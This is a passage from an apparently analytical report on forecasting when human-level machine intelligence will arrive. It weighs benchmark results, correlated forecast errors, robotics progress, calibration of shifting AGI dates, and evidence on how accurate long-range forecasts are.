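### One factor for a benchmark and for all human work?

A benchmark tests one kind of task, while HLMI requires every kind, so HLMI arrives only when machines master the last one. Suppose someone in 2023 expected machines to master desk work by 2039 and physical work by 2047. If desk work takes half as long as expected, machines master it in 2031, but HLMI still arrives in 2047. Errors about desk work matter more for LEAP's AGI, which leaves out physical work, but even its date depends on the office occupation that machines take longest to master.

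Progress on desk work would bring the other tasks forward only if AI sped up its own development and solved robotics too, as some of the forecasters with the earliest dates expect. But that is a separate argument about how AI research works, and the forecasting record does little to support it.

Suppose two views are equally likely. The first is that forecasts are too late for every kind of task, and HLMI arrives in 2035. The second is that they are too late only for work on a computer, and HLMI arrives in 2047. Both views predict early results in mathematics, so ten more of these wouldn't change the odds. But suppose the chance of robots being this late at folding laundry is 20% on the first view and 60% on the second. The laundry result then lowers the probability of the first view from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. These probabilities are invented, but results from physical work and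 ordinary jobs are better evidence about when HLMI will arrive than further results in mathematics.

### Objections to using the milestone record

**Benchmarks test what is easy to measure.** Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Models can also score highly because they saw the questions in training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 RAND review, cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on the MMLU test 57% of the time.

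The best reply is that AI has also beaten forecasts that no developer could meet by training for a test. A model cannot memorise the answer to an unsolved problem, and customers have little reason to pay for a system that is only good at benchmarks. *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. But revenue shows only that AI is useful for many tasks, and HLMI also requires AI to do the tasks that nobody would yet buy it for.

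**One surprise can cause many forecast errors.** Language models caused most of the early results, so the errors are not independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, then *n* errors give about as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten errors are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

A single technology improved translation, essays, programming and proofs, so the errors on these milestones share a cause. This greatly weakens the evidence that forecasters have a lasting bias, and the errors are a poor reason to distrust forecasters on every subject. But AGI has to be general, and in 2016 hardly anyone expected one method to work for so many things. The method's success is therefore a reason to expect faster progress on other desk work.

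**HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) include physical work.** According to *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. Their success rate is 89.4% on RLBench, a test run in software simulation, but homes are far less predictable.

A score of 12% can rise quickly. In the same report, AI agents went from 12% to about 66% in one year on OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer. Robots will probably take longer because developers can run computer tasks millions of times cheaply, while practice in simulation hasn't yet prepared robots well enough for real homes. This objection about robots is the strongest one for HLMI and FAOL. It doesn't apply to LEAP's AGI and applies only partly to strong AGI, which requires a good deal of physical work.

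**The last tasks may take longest.** The RAND review points out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Forecasters should already have allowed for this, because their dates are for the whole milestone. They were also wrong about which tasks would come last. The 2023 respondents predicted that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem three years after HLMI, but it solved one while HLMI still seemed some way off. The remaining tasks may therefore be easier or harder than people think, so this objection is a reason to widen the range of dates more than to move it later.

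### Should forecasts keep moving earlier?

Forecast dates for AGI have often moved earlier, but a well-calibrated forecaster should not expect their own forecast to keep moving in that direction. A forecaster who expects to raise their probability from 50% to 60% next year already thinks 50% is too low and should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is.

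The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2040. At the beginning of 2027, Flat, the imaginary forecaster from the start of this report, gives that event a 50% chance and gives AGI a 4.8% chance of arriving during the year. Flat's probability for the 2040 event rises to 100% if AGI arrives in 2027, and falls to 47.5% if it doesn't and there is no other news. The weighted average is 0.048 × 100% + 0.952 × 47.5%, which is 50%.

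In an uneventful year without AGI, a calibrated forecaster should slightly lower their probability of AGI by 2040 and move their median date later. If the date moves earlier instead, the forecaster probably got unexpected news or had reacted too little to older news, or, in a group, the members changed. Only a lasting habit of reacting too little would justify choosing an earlier date before more news arrives.

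The Metaculus date for "general" AI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2031 in early 2025, moving earlier by roughly eight years per year. Another year of that trend would have put AGI in 2023, a year already past. Instead, the date slipped by two years over the next year. Forecasters may well have reacted too slowly before 2025, but the size of past moves did not help predict the next one.

Other forecasters also moved their forecasts later in 2025. The RAND review mentions Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who said in October that AGI was a decade away, which would be 2035. It also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030. That overstates the change, because 2027 was the year he and his colleagues thought most likely, not his median. His median was already 2028, so it moved by about two years.

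His group moved its dates earlier again in 2026, starting with a post that Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!". The large move in November followed an acceleration that Lifland and colleagues called "very unexpected". Calibrated forecasters would often move their dates in both directions and make a large move after surprising news, but people who overreact could do the same. A handful of revisions is too few to tell which explanation is right.

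LEAP's members also moved in both directions. When experts and superforecasters rated AI's importance a second time, about 40 raised their rating by more than one level and about 29 lowered theirs by that much. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Still, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%.

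The RAND review sees a stronger signal in the shift of surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models toward earlier dates over five years. It treats these methods as independent, but the people behind them read about the same new AI models and often look at the same METR charts. The review also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to errors in the same direction. The shared shift is good evidence that progress since 2020 was faster than people had expected, but not that today's dates are still too late.

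### Does accuracy over one year predict accuracy over twenty?

Very little research exists on this question. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020) listed it as an open problem. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser examined old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, few stated a level of confidence, and the information needed to check them was often missing.

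The available figures suggest that forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they are made. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) summarises, found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts made up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of those made further ahead. The years 2035 to 2040 are nine to fourteen years away, so most of them fall in the less accurate range. But a low success rate doesn't show whether forecasts were too early or too late, so it is a reason for more uncertainty in both directions.

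The most careful test comes from world politics. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons and whose borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. They compared specialists with educated people from other fields, using the Brier score, where lower is better:

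| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in error for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists were better on nuclear weapons, and accuracy on that topic declined slowly. On borders they had no advantage, and accuracy declined two and a half times as fast. This is some evidence that people who understand a subject well enough to beat others at short range keep an advantage at long range. But it comes from only two topics and very few forecasters, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes quickly, so long-range forecasts about it could lose accuracy much faster.

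The study found that most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in five years raised their probabilities too little for longer periods, which would make AGI dates too late. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance is 36% over ten years (1 − 0.8²) and 67% over 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵). ESPAI's 2023 respondents seem to have avoided this mistake as a group. Those who gave probabilities put HLMI at 18% within ten years on average, which implies 33% within twenty years by the same formula. Their average answer for twenty years was 35%.

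Forecasts of AI can't yet provide a comparable test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions of the 2022 tournament and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. So the institute couldn't use the short-range results to decide whose long-range views to trust. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for AGI dates.

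The RAND review reaches much the same conclusion about AGI. Nobody can score the forecasts yet because AGI hasn't arrived, and someone who correctly predicts next year's test score may still be badly wrong about general intelligence. There is also no evidence on how to weight AI researchers' forecasts against superforecasters'. Outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or check them for coding errors. The review rates the robustness of the shift towards earlier dates as "high" and that of specific dates as "low". A note explains that these ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date, so even the "high" rating is no reason to prefer 2035 to 2047.

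Better evidence is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify LEAP's most accurate members and see what they believe about other topics. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, which will show whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight.
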